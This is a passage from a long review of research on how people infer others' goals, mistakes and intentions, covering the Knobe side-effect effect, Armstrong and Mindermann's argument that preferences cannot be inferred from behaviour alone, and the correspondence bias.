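
People did not always notice the mistakes they were allowing for. After the last two films, Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none, but participants detected only 81% of the real ones in the mazes and 70% in the block task, and they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. Observers can apparently infer what someone was trying to do without being able to say what went wrong.

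Considering every combination of goal, belief and mistake takes a lot of computation, and people may avoid most of it. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) proposed a strategy in which an observer starts with a simple assumption about what the agent knows and switches to another only when the agent's behaviour stops fitting it. They had people find their way through mazes with different amounts of information about the exits and routes. Switching between simple models predicted people's moves better than one model that considered all the possibilities at once, and took less computation. This shows that the strategy works, but not that human observers use it. If they do, that would explain why an observer might think of ignorance only after seeing a driver walk away from a reserved bay without hurrying.

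### Movements with no outside purpose

In all these cases the agent was trying to achieve something, even if it failed. But a person dancing alone in a field doesn't seem to be trying to reach or change anything. In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) asked what people infer when they see deliberate movements with no such purpose.

In one experiment, adults watched an animated character called Tim jump, move left and back, jump, move right and back, and then start again. For 26 participants, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said he intended to sort them. Another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said Tim's intention was the movement itself, such as "to jump, and then slide". Another 33 thought of something outside him, such as an object he was trying to reach. Only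 two said he had no intention.

People's predictions suggest that they believed the movements were Tim's goal, rather than naming them because they had nothing else to say. Among those who had named only the movement as his goal, 84% expected the left-right pattern to continue, compared with 58% of those who had seen the same film and named a goal outside the movement. In a second experiment, the researchers asked what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. Most of the 60 participants answered that they didn't know or that there was no secret, and nobody answered that the movements were the secret.

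The second experiment also tested whether the movements had to look deliberate. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 people thought that moving was his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

In a third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. None of 30 people thought that jumping was the goal. When he jumped towards the box and then back, 10 of 30 thought so. When he jumped towards it, back, and towards it again, 12 of 30 did, even though he finished in the same place as when he went straight there. So people were responding to the inefficient route, not to the lack of any overall change.

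Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Any movement fits some goal of the form "move like that", but there are so many such goals that each must have a low prior. They compare inferring a goal to guessing whether a computer is printing even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, powers of two are the better guess, because there are fewer of them. From 2 to 100 there are 50 even numbers and six powers of two, so a random choice of powers of two is about 69 times as likely to produce that pair. A goal outside the movement itself has a similar advantage if it requires the movements the observer saw. People infer that the movement was its own goal when the act is clearly deliberate and no outside goal explains it well.

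These experiments involved no rules, but the same reasoning suggests when observers would conclude that someone broke a rule for the sake of breaking it. A wish to defy rules could explain almost any violation, so it is a poor explanation for why a driver parked illegally if she was late and only one bay was free. It is a better explanation if she had read the sign, passed up empty bays on both sides, and strolled away.

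### Nonconformity as a signal

People also break norms to be seen doing it. In *The Red Sneakers Effect*, Bellezza, Gino and Keinan (2014) found that observers often attribute higher status and competence to people who do not conform, such as someone who enters a luxury boutique in gym clothes or wears red sneakers in a professional setting. The people they studied included shop assistants in Milan, business leaders on an executive course and members of a country club at a black-tie party, according to Quartz's *This is what makes dressing down a status symbol*.

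Observers seem to reason that a person who breaks a dress code has enough status to do so safely. People of high status have less to fear from disapproval, so breaking the code is evidence of status as well as of a liking for comfortable clothes. Bellezza and colleagues report that observers infer status because they see the person as autonomous, and that the strength of this inference depends on how much the observers themselves want to be unique.

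Gym clothes in a boutique are weaker evidence that a visitor is a wealthy regular if the visitor may not know how people dress there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one visitor in ten is a wealthy regular, and that regulars wear gym clothes on 20% of visits and other people on 2%. Gym clothes then raise the probability that a visitor is a regular from 0.10 to 0.53. Now suppose that one in five of the other visitors don't know what people wear there and come in gym clothes on 30% of visits, while the rest still do so on 2%. The probability then rises only to 0.23.

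Bellezza and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the nonconformity looked unintentional, when the observer did not know the setting, and when there was no shared standard of formal conduct. In the first case, the person does not seem to have chosen to risk a social penalty. In the second, the observer cannot tell that there is a penalty to risk, and in the third, no penalty exists.

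### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Observers who allow for mistakes must estimate both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They studied programs that learn what people want, but note that the result also applies to human observers.

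They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns these values into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense and biases. Together they produce a policy, π, which is a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer in the proof already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer cannot help. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that leads from one to the other, namely a planner that produces this policy whatever the person values. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Suppose a driver uses a reserved bay in emergencies and never otherwise. At least four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

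| What she values | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Keeping the rule, except in emergencies | Sensibly |
| Breaking the rule, except in emergencies | Always picks what is worst by her own lights |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine whatever she values |
| Doing exactly what she does in each situation | Always takes the action she values most at that moment |

A friend who wanted to give someone what she values could go badly wrong. Whatever the friend did, some reward function consistent with that person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the largest possible.

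Most people would dismiss three of these explanations as contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones (the principle known as Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy also generate it, since one need only apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
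2. A program for the driver who values nothing, or for the driver who values exactly what she does, needs only the policy and a few extra lines. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. To turn the sensible driver into the perverse one, the program reverses what she values and reverses how she plans. This takes very little extra code, so the two are about equally simple.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Under that assumption, simplicity gives no basis for choosing between the sensible driver and the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, so simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example,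 an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting someone's values from their behaviour.

### Replies, and what people assume

The conjecture is open to challenge. If behaviour comes roughly from wanting and planning, a sensible account of someone's values and biases may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The same reasoning might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always write the whole history of the universe into the "laws" and leave the starting conditions blank. However, neither objection helps rule out the perverse driver, who is about as simple as the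 sensible one whatever generates the behaviour.

In the discussion after an online talk by Armstrong, Daniel Filan raised an objection that applies to the perverse driver. He suggested that not everything in the head that affects decisions is a preference, and that preferring something means being more inclined to choose it. On that understanding, someone who reliably avoids a thing does not prefer it, so the perverse driver is impossible by definition. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion of preference is necessary. He replied that assumptions about how a mind is organised rule out a huge number of explanations, but that a few loose assumptions do not rule out nearly enough.

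The proof applies only when no such assumptions are made. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement to show that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. In their view, people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

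Experiments suggest what some of these assumptions are. Six-month-old infants already expect agents to act efficiently. Adults expect a goal to last from one moment to the next, and they look for a purpose outside a movement before concluding that the movement itself is the goal. They also seem to expect some mistakes, such as failing to look ahead or mixing up two letters, but not others, such as always choosing the worst option. With these assumptions, an observer can use Bayes' rule to learn a lot about a particular person. In a similar approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first attempt, a program starts with a model of human planning as nearly rational and then adjusts it to fit people's systematic errors.

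Talking to the driver does not remove the need for assumptions, because what she says and does in response is also behaviour that the observer must interpret. If she says that she hadn't seen the sign, and moves her car, the natural conclusion is that she didn't know the rule. But this follows only if people usually mean what they say and act on new information to get what they want. An observer who doubted both assumptions could not establish them by watching more drivers.

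## Norm violations and judgments that a side effect was intentional

People foresee some effects of their actions without aiming at them. A driver who parks in a reserved bay to reach a pharmacy may know that the bay's owner will have to park elsewhere, without wanting that to happen. It is not obvious whether she inconveniences the owner intentionally, and people's judgments in such cases depend on more than what the agent wanted.

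Knobe (2003) used a story about a company chairman who says he doesn't care at all about the environment, only about profit. One group read that his new programme would harm the environment, and 82% said he harmed it intentionally. Another group read the same story with "help" instead of "harm", and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. This difference is called the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect. Holton (2010), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, notes that follow-up studies found it in other languages and cultures, and in children as young as four.

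### Why the difference is puzzling

In 1997 Malle and Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. They found five elements in the answers: a desire for the outcome, a belief that the act will produce it, an intention to produce it, awareness of what one is doing, and the skill to do it. The chairman foresees the side effect in both stories but never expresses a desire for it or an intention to produce it, so by this definition people should have said both times that he did not produce it intentionally.

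The result also reverses the usual order of reasoning. A court decides whether a killing was intentional before it chooses between murder and manslaughter. If theory of mind serves only to predict and explain behaviour, an observer should likewise be able to work out what was in the chairman's mind without first deciding whether the outcome was good. Uttich and Lombrozo distinguish three ways to read the result:

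- Moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action (the intuitive moralist view).
- The concept is not a moral one, but something such as a wish to blame distorts how people apply it (the biased scientist view).
- Breaking a norm is evidence about the agent's mind, and people make sensible use of it (the rational scientist view).

Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, defends the first. As Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe it in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, people place the agent's attitude to an outcome on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour, and compare it with the attitude they expect by default. By default, a person is slightly against harming the environment and slightly in favour of helping it. An indifferent chairman is therefore more favourable to harm than he should be, and less favourable to help,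 so people call only the harm intentional. Kelley, in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept of intentional action serves to focus our evaluation on some of the things people do, which would explain why it responds to norms.

On the second reading, the psychologist Mark Alicke proposes that people blame the chairman first and then exaggerate how intentional the harm was to justify the blame. Others suspect that participants are reluctant to say "he didn't harm it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and brain evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call bad consequences intentional, while a separate process governs their answers about good ones.

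On the third reading, people respond to how little the chairman values the environment when he harms it for profit. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that people may treat this low ranking as enough to meet the requirements of desire and intention. That stretches the word "desire", since someone can prefer profit to a clean river without wanting the river dirty. They also suggest that people may instead call an act intentional when the agent clearly had another option, which is true of anyone who breaks a norm.

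### What the harm adds to the chairman's words

The rational scientist view requires the harm to be informative, which we can check with Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of all chairmen are indifferent to the environment, and that 95% of them would start a programme that harms it, compared with 30% of other chairmen. Suppose also that 95% of both groups would start a programme that helps the environment. With these invented numbers and no other evidence about the chairman, an observer who sees him start a harmful programme raises the probability that he is indifferent from 0.50 to 0.76. If the programme is helpful, the probability stays at 0.50.

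But the chairman has also said that he doesn't care at all. If half of indifferent chairmen would say that, and only 1% of the others, the remark alone raises the probability that he is indifferent to 0.98 in both stories. An observer who believes him then learns almost nothing more from what he does, because the harm raises the probability only to 0.99 and the help leaves it at 0.98.

The harm matters more if observers distrust the remark. If, say, one in five chairmen who care about the environment would talk like this in front of a vice-president, the remark would raise the probability of indifference only to 0.71, and the harm would then raise it to 0.89. So the rational scientist view works best if people partly distrust what the chairman says. If inferred indifference were all that mattered, the gap between the harm and help cases should also grow when the chairman says nothing about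 his attitude.

### Changing the norm and keeping the harm

In Knobe's stories, the chairman who breaks a norm also does harm. Uttich and Lombrozo separated the two in their first experiment, in which 300 undergraduates each read one of twelve stories. In one, the chairman learns that his programme has a 25% chance of harming the environment. A regulator with no power of enforcement has set a standard for such programmes, which allows a risk of up to 5% in one version and up to 45% in the other. The chairman says he doesn't care and goes ahead, and the harm occurs. His act, the risk and the harm are the same in both versions, but he breaks the standard only if the limit is 5%.

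Other stories varied whether the side effect broke a convention. In one pair, the chairman's programme will turn the company's products black, and the industry's custom is to make them darker than blue in one version and lighter than blue in the other. Similar pairs involved a doctor and a trucking company. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was to say that the agent brought about the side effect intentionally.

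Across stories, ratings were higher when the agent broke the norm (p < .01), and the effect did not differ detectably between moral and conventional norms. Even breaking a custom about colour raised ratings, which is hard to explain if people respond only to good and bad outcomes.

For the chairman's environmental story alone, however, the average was 5.2 when he broke the standard and 4.8 when he kept it, and this difference was not significant with 50 participants (p = .37). Uttich and Lombrozo repeated the comparison with 431 people and found averages of 4.96 and 4.42, respectively (p < .01). The difference in the larger study is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a third of a standard deviation.

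Both averages were above the midpoint, so participants leaned towards calling the harm intentional even when the chairman kept to the standard. Uttich and Lombrozo think participants also applied the general norm against harming the environment, which he broke either way. If so, the experiment varied only a small part of what made his decision a violation.

An earlier conference paper by Uttich and Lombrozo, *Moral norms inform mental state ascriptions*, varied the risk itself with 104 participants. When the environment suffered, the average rating was 4.31 if the chairman had known of a 5% risk and 5.50 if he had known of a 95% risk. When the environment benefited, the chance of benefit made no difference (2.38 and 2.27). The result fits the rational scientist view, because a chairman who accepts a 95% risk reveals less concern than one who accepts 5%. But people would presumably also blame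 him more for taking the greater risk, so the result fits the blame account too.

### Heroes and villains

An industry standard may also teach people what counts as harmful. Someone who reads that regulators allow a risk of 45% may conclude that 25% is nothing to worry about, and so judge the outcome itself less harshly. To avoid this, Uttich and Lombrozo used side effects that people already had firm views about in their second experiment, which had 96 participants. They reversed the agent's norms instead, by having the agent work for either a superhero or a supervillain.

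In one story, a henchman plans to rob a bank by releasing a gas. He hears that traces of it will make the townspeople more vulnerable to a poison in their water or, in another version, less vulnerable, and says he doesn't care about their health either way. Participants rated harm as more intentional than help for the superhero's team, as usual, but rated help as somewhat more intentional than harm for the henchmen. The team's norms changed the pattern (p < .01), though the reversed difference was smaller than the usual one.

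Participants thought that harming the town was bad, whoever did it. Yet their ratings of intentionality correlated with how bad the side effect was from the team's point of view (0.39), but not significantly with how bad it was from the participants' own (0.17).

This shows that people's own moral opinions don't determine whether they judge a side effect to be intentional. Evaluation may still play a part, because participants had to answer as the supervillain's assistant, as if their boss had asked. Someone playing that role may well judge Bob's good deed to be bad work and blame him for it. A defender of either rival view could say that participants evaluated Bob as usual, but used the values of the role instead of their own.

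The philosopher Ron Mallon found no such reversal in a story about a terrorist who wants to harm Americans. In one version, the terrorist's plan will also harm Australians, and in the other it will also help orphans. He considers both side effects good. Participants said that he harmed the Australians intentionally but did not help the orphans intentionally. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that the story does not specify the terrorist's norms, so participants may have kept a general norm against harming people without reason. That is possible, but the rational scientist view could then accommodate either result. To test the view, researchers have to establish beforehand which norms participants will apply.

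Other cases count against the idea that people call a side effect intentional because it is bad. Most participants in one study said the company president who maximised total sales intentionally reduced sales in one division, though they did not think the reduction was bad. Another group thought the joblessness caused by the reluctant city planner was bad, but did not agree that he caused it intentionally. Both results fit Uttich and Lombrozo's view, because the president broke a norm and the planner had already said how he felt.

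### Separating badness from norm status

Papadopoulos and Hayes (2018), in *What matters when judging intentionality*, independently varied whether a side effect was good or bad and whether it broke a norm. Breaking a norm affected judgments of intentionality for both good and bad side effects. It also made a side effect seem worse, even when the norm was supposed to be neutral, which confirms the worry about the first experiment. But breaking a norm still made a difference after they statistically controlled for how bad the side effect seemed. Their study is the best evidence that norms matter beyond making an outcome look bad, though this control depends on the quality of the ratings used.

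In Papadopoulos's doctoral thesis, *What matters when judging intentionality*, the effect did not appear in a first attempt with artificial norms, but it did appear in later attempts with a North American online sample and with a more sensitive rating scale. The last study in the thesis found some evidence that people with better theory of mind show a larger side-effect effect, after controlling for general intelligence. If the effect were simply an error, one might expect these people to show a smaller effect.

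The studies with psychiatric diagnoses are less favourable to the rational scientist view. In one story from *What Can the Side-Effect Effect Teach Us about How Intentionality Is Attributed* (Papadopoulos, 2024), Arthur gets out of going to a party. In one version, his girlfriend misses seeing an old friend, which upsets her; in the other, she misses seeing an old rival, which pleases her. Some participants also read that Arthur has an anxiety disorder. On the rational scientist view, the diagnosis should have made upsetting her seem less intentional, because avoiding parties is normal for someone with his condition, but it made no difference.

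The ratings remained just as insensitive to the diagnosis when Papadopoulos stated the relevant norms explicitly, and when participants had some expertise in psychiatric disorders. These results count against one possible reply, that the diagnosis changes what people expect Arthur to do but not what he ought to do, since he still has a reason not to upset his girlfriend.

### Knowingly breaking a norm

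Holton argues that people break a norm intentionally if they break it knowingly, but follow a norm intentionally only if it guides what they do, so that they would have acted differently if it had required something else. He uses this difference to explain the side-effect effect, without supposing that observers infer a hidden desire. The chairman breaks the norm intentionally when he knows that his programme will harm the environment. When the programme will help the environment, he does not follow the norm intentionally, because he would have started the programme regardless of the norm.

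The same difference applies to everyday rules. A driver who knows the speed limit and exceeds it is speeding intentionally, even if she only wants to get home. A driver stuck behind a tractor keeps to the limit without intentionally obeying it. But Holton's account needs a further step to explain Knobe's result, because Knobe asked whether the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, not whether he intentionally broke a norm.

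Hindriks gives a related explanation based on how agents respond to reasons. The harm gave the chairman a reason against the programme, and he disregarded it. Cova explains that Hindriks wanted to preserve the idea that judgments about intentional action concern the agent's frame of mind, not the moral value of the act.

Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, tested how much the agent's knowledge matters. They repeated twelve earlier studies of how breaking a norm affects other judgments, including what caused an outcome, how free or happy an agent was, and what the agent was in favour of, and added versions in which the agent does not know about the violation. In one of the original stories, a captain has to throw cargo overboard to save his ship. People think he was forced to if the boxes contain his wife's art collection, but much less so if he knows stowaways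 are hiding inside.

In two large experiments, Kirfel and Phillips found that the effects of norm violations depended largely on whether the agent knew about the violation. Holton would expect this for judgments about the mind, as would Uttich and Lombrozo. But the same pattern appeared in judgments that are not obviously about the mind, such as those about causation. Kirfel and Phillips consider this evidence for a single explanation of all these effects. They also found that people are less likely to consider what an agent could have done differently if the agent was ignorant.

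### What the chairman knew

People's judgments of what the chairman knew also depend on the outcome. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found in 2010 that people more readily agree that he knew the programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help. This is called the epistemic side-effect effect, where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge. The difference is odd because the vice-president tells him about the effect in the same way in both stories.

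Mark Alfano, Beebe and Brian Robinson proposed in 2012 that people have good reason to think about the consequences of an action when they are about to break a norm, but not when they are about to keep one. Observers therefore more readily attribute a belief about the side effect to someone who breaks a norm. Since knowing something and doing it intentionally both normally involve belief, this inference could explain why observers are also more likely to say that a norm-breaker knew about the side effect and that he brought it about intentionally.

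This is reasonable as a general rule. Someone who parks in a reserved bay is probably thinking about the sign, while someone who parks in an ordinary one may not remember any sign at all. The rule applies less well to the chairman, who mentions the environment himself in both stories, so an observer has little reason to think he had forgotten about the benefit a moment later. If people attribute less knowledge to him when the side effect is a benefit, they are probably using a rule that works elsewhere rather than responding to the evidence in the story.

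### Rules, customs and natural regularities

Holton's account applies only to prescriptive norms. Uttich and Lombrozo suspected that statistical norms would have a similar effect, because unexpected behaviour is informative too. Proft and colleagues tested this in Germany with stories about Snoj, who buys fertiliser on the planet Zeik to make his tree grow. The seller warns him that the fertiliser will also affect the flowers next to the tree, and Snoj says he doesn't care. The table shows how strongly 320 participants agreed, on average, that he brought about the side effect intentionally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

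| What participants knew | Side effect breaks the norm | Side effect fits the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The flowers belong to someone who loves them | 4.88 | 3.45 |
| A rule allows only yellow flowers in gardens | 4.23 | 3.23 |
| People grow only yellow flowers in their gardens | 4.60 | 3.50 |
| All flowers on the planet are yellow | 3.15 | 3.45 |

The first three differences are significant and the last is not. A custom therefore had about as much effect as a rule, while a mere regularity of nature had none. (The overall test of whether the effect varied between norms fell just short of significance, at p = .054.)

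In further studies, Proft and colleagues asked other participants about possible causes of this pattern. When there was a moral norm or a rule, participants thought that Snoj ought to prefer one fertiliser over another, and they blamed him more for breaking it. They did neither when there was only a custom. On a planet where all flowers are yellow, they were clearly more surprised by blue flowers than by yellow ones, although the colour did not affect judgments of intentionality there. The only measure that followed the pattern in the table was the attitude that participants thought the inhabitants would normally have towards the outcome.

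Proft and colleagues then varied that attitude. In the version where all flowers are yellow, 80 participants read that most people on Zeik would be either reluctant or excited about blue flowers. Average agreement that Snoj grew the blue flowers intentionally was 4.35 among participants who read "reluctant" and 3.18 among those who read "excited" (p = .02).

They take these results to support Knobe's comparison with a default attitude. The results count against a version of the rational scientist view on which surprise is what matters. But if nobody on Zeik minds blue flowers, most people would have bought the fertiliser, so Snoj's purchase is uninformative however odd the flowers look. If most people would be reluctant to buy it, his purchase suggests that he is not. An observer using Bayes' rule, with the default attitude as the prior, would also distinguish the cases this way. The experiments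 therefore cannot show whether people treat that attitude as a standard or as a starting guess about Snoj.

Conventional norms already affect judgments of whether a side effect was intentional at ages four and five. Earlier studies compared a boy who takes a frog to a girl's house "just for himself", which makes her happy, with one who takes it there "anyway", which upsets her. The word "anyway" suggests that the second boy considered her feelings and ignored them, so the children may have responded to that instead of the outcome. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015) kept the agent's attitude the same. Its 54 participants, aged four and five, saw stories such as one in which someone lets a mouse out of a cage to play and a rabbit gets out too. In some versions, the rabbit getting out frightened or pleased its owner. In others, it broke or followed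 a rule about whether rabbits belong in cages.

The children more often said that the agent acted intentionally when the side effect broke a norm. This makes it less likely that the effect comes only from hints in conversation, because children of that age do not yet pick up such hints the way adults do. The study detected no difference between the two kinds of norm, but its main analysis had only 23 children for each kind and could easily have missed a difference.

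### What the chairman is like

Sripada (2011), in *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect*, also thinks that people's judgments depend on the chairman's mind, but more on his lasting values than on his desires at the time. A person can oppose trade unions, for example, without wanting to harm any particular union. On this account, people conclude from the chairman's words that he is against the environment. Harming the environment fits that attitude and helping it conflicts with it, so only the harm seems intentional. This would explain the effect even if people infer the same attitude in both stories.

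To separate values from morality, Sripada varied the organisation affected by the chairman's programme. In each story, the programme either helps a neighbouring organisation called Beta or harms it, forcing it to shut down. Beta is a charity that cleans up polluted parks, a chemical company that pollutes them, or a clinic that performs late-term abortions. The 450 participants rated how intentional the act was and how bad the outcome was on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means clearly intentional or very bad.

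| What Beta is | Harm: intentional | Help: intentional | Harm: how bad | Help: how bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1.11 | −1.91 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Polluting company | 0.60 | −1.37 | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Abortion clinic | 0.53 | −1.60 | 0.60 | −0.24 |

Participants thought harming the polluting company was, if anything, good, but still said the chairman did it intentionally. This is strong evidence against the claim that people call a side effect intentional because they consider it bad. Participants did not agree that the chairman desired the harm, but they thought he was strongly against Beta in all three cases. Their own opinion of Beta had little or no relation to the attitude they attributed to him.

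Sripada's account leaves open how people infer the chairman's attitude from his remark. Indifference to the environment is as consistent with helping it as with harming it, so people must have heard "I don't care at all" as hostility or contempt. That reading is natural when he is about to shut down a charity, but less natural when he is about to help one.

### What the harm depended on

In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German (2021) propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. The agent's attitude has to cause the outcome in the ordinary way, through the agent's own decision. If a king's advisers read in his brain that he would like a bridge, and build it without asking him, his wish caused the bridge but he did not build it intentionally.

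One explanation of the chairman's case relies on how people judge causes. They imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and they more readily imagine alternatives in which everything is normal. A normal chairman would care about the environment. If this one had cared, he would have rejected the harmful programme, so his attitude made a difference to the harm. He would have started a helpful programme whether he cared or not, so in that case his attitude made no difference. Observers can reach these conclusions without learning anything new about him.

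In one study, 198 people rated on a nine-point scale whether the chairman's lack of concern caused the outcome. The average rating was 7.23 when the outcome was harmful and 4.42 when it was helpful. Their ratings of whether he acted intentionally differed even more, averaging 7.26 for harm and 3.06 for help. Judgments about causation may therefore explain only part of the effect.

A stronger test compared causation with inference. A professor asks a committee of two for new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. Some participants read that both votes were necessary, and others read that one was enough. The table gives the average agreement of 133 people on a scale from 1 to 7.

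| Judgment | Mr A | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted intentionally (both votes necessary) | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| Acted intentionally (one vote enough) | 5.39 | 4.83 |
| His wish caused the result (both votes necessary) | 4.58 | 5.57 |
| His wish caused the result (one vote enough) | 4.95 | 4.20 |
| His vote shows that he cared (both versions together) | 4.49 | 6.07 |

If both votes are necessary, the result usually depends on Mr B, because Mr A can be relied on. If one vote is enough, Mr A's usually produces the result and Mr B's adds nothing. Participants' judgments of intentionality reversed between the two versions, as did their judgments of causation. But in both versions they thought that Mr B's unusual vote revealed more about his wishes, by about the same amount.

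This is direct evidence that an act can reveal more about an agent's wishes and yet seem less intentional. It goes against the link Uttich and Lombrozo draw between the two, but the last row supports their claim that violations are informative. The case is also quite different from the chairman's. The professor's computers were the purpose of the vote, not a side effect, Mr B departed only from his own habits, and the differences in intentionality were about half a point.

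Quillien and German's account also has gaps. If a poor marksman hits the bull's-eye by luck, most people deny that he hit it intentionally. If he kills his aunt with an equally lucky shot, most say that he killed her intentionally. His wish to kill is abnormal, which should make it seem more of a cause of her death, but the luck should make it seem less of one. Quillien and German acknowledge that current models of causal judgment do not clearly predict which effect will be stronger.

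### How much of the effect comes from evidence

Observers' use of norm violations as evidence about the mind probably explains less than half of the side-effect effect. When Uttich and Lombrozo used the standard chairman story, the average rating was 5.3 for harm and 1.4 for help, a gap of 3.9 points. Changing only the industry's standard moved the rating by 0.54 points, about a seventh of that gap. This comparison understates the influence of norms, because the chairman broke the general norm against environmental harm in both versions.

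Sripada's stories weaken the norm further, because no clear rule forbids harming a polluter. The gap between harm and help was still 66% as large for the polluting company as for the charity, and 71% as large for the clinic. On these figures, about a third of the effect depends on the norm. The share could be higher if participants thought nobody should casually ruin a neighbour's business, whatever it does. It could also be lower, because some of that third may come from judgments about causes rather than inferences about the mind.

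There is more support for the broader claim that people respond to what they think the chairman is like, whether they learn it from a violation or from his own words. In Sripada's data, the attitudes that participants attributed to the chairman statistically accounted for between 41% and 62% of the difference between harm and help, while the badness of the outcome accounted for no significant part. These figures don't establish the direction of influence, because participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, and someone who had just called the harm intentional might describe the chairman as more hostile to be consistent.

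The evidential reading does best with the story of the doctor. Uttich and Lombrozo found average ratings of 4.5 when the treatment hurt the patient's stomach and 2.3 when it helped, a gap just over half as large as the chairman's. One would expect this smaller gap if the doctor's duty to lower the patient's blood pressure already explains the harm.

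## Where people's inferences depart from the evidence

People who read about the doctor seem to allow for the duty that explains his decision. In other experiments, people allow too little for such pressures, misjudge what their own group thinks, or form firmer beliefs about good people than about bad ones. These departures from the models may have different causes. People may combine evidence in ways that violate Bayes' rule, which would refute the rational models as descriptions of human reasoning. They may follow the rule but start from a different prior or likelihood than the models assume. Or they may fail to use something they know because attending to it takes effort.

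### Attitudes behind assigned essays

Jones and Harris had 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Castro's Cuba. Some were told that the writer's instructor had assigned the side to argue, others that the writer had chosen it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). A second experiment presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate. The table gives the average estimates.

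| Essay | Exam answer | Debate speech |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro, side chosen | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| For Castro, side assigned | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| Against Castro, side chosen | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Against Castro, side assigned | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Readers' ratings of assigned writers differed by 21 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second, depending on which side the writers argued. These differences were about half as large as those between writers who had chosen their side. There should have been no difference between assigned writers if the assignment fully explained the essay.

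The readers knew that the writer's side had been assigned. In the second experiment, those who read an assigned speech for Castro rated the writer's freedom of choice at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write an essay on an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference. In a third experiment, on racial segregation, listeners still inferred attitudes from assigned speeches, even though the speakers had a list of ready-made arguments to use.

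The correspondence bias, also called the fundamental attribution error, is the tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain (Gilbert and Malone, 1995, *The Correspondence Bias*). It is easy to reproduce. In *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), 7,197 people read an essay on capital punishment by a student who had been told which side to take. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), readers rated the writer's real attitude at 10.98 on average after an essay in favour and 4.45 after an essay against. Nalipay found the same tendency among 145 students in the Philippines, using essays about a law on reproductive health.

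### How much of the inference is justified

Walker, Smith and Vul argue in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world* (2015) that researchers judged these readers by the wrong standard. Assigning an essay seldom guarantees that everyone will write it. In a 1980 study by Sherman, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in support of a controversial school policy. An assigned essay is therefore some evidence of its writer's views, because the writer did not object strongly enough to refuse.

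In their model, the probability *q* of an act depends on the pressure of the situation, *s*, and the person's disposition, *d*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *s* + *d*

Positive values make the act more likely and negative values make it less likely. If both are zero, the person is as likely to act as not. The observer knows *s*, sees the act and uses Bayes' rule to infer *d*.

Walker and colleagues give the example of a visitor who puts money in a museum's donation jar. If nobody else is watching, the observer should judge the visitor's generosity to be 0.39 standard deviations above average. If the visitor has just said that he is broke and must choose between donating and lunch, the estimate rises to 0.75. If a member of staff is standing over him and pleading for funds, it falls to 0.08, but not to zero, because a very stingy person would still not donate.

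The model of the Castro essays rests on the assumption that 88% of people with no opinion would write what they were told to. Under that assumption, the model's inferences, like the readers', were weaker for assigned essays than for chosen ones.

*Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (2022), by the same three researchers, adds evidence that is hard to explain if people simply overrate character. In 1982 Quattrone told readers of an essay about legalising marijuana what the writer really thought, and asked how much pressure the writer had been under. Even when the writer's own opinion explained the essay, readers inferred some pressure to take that position. The model predicts this, because opinions don't fully determine what people write either.

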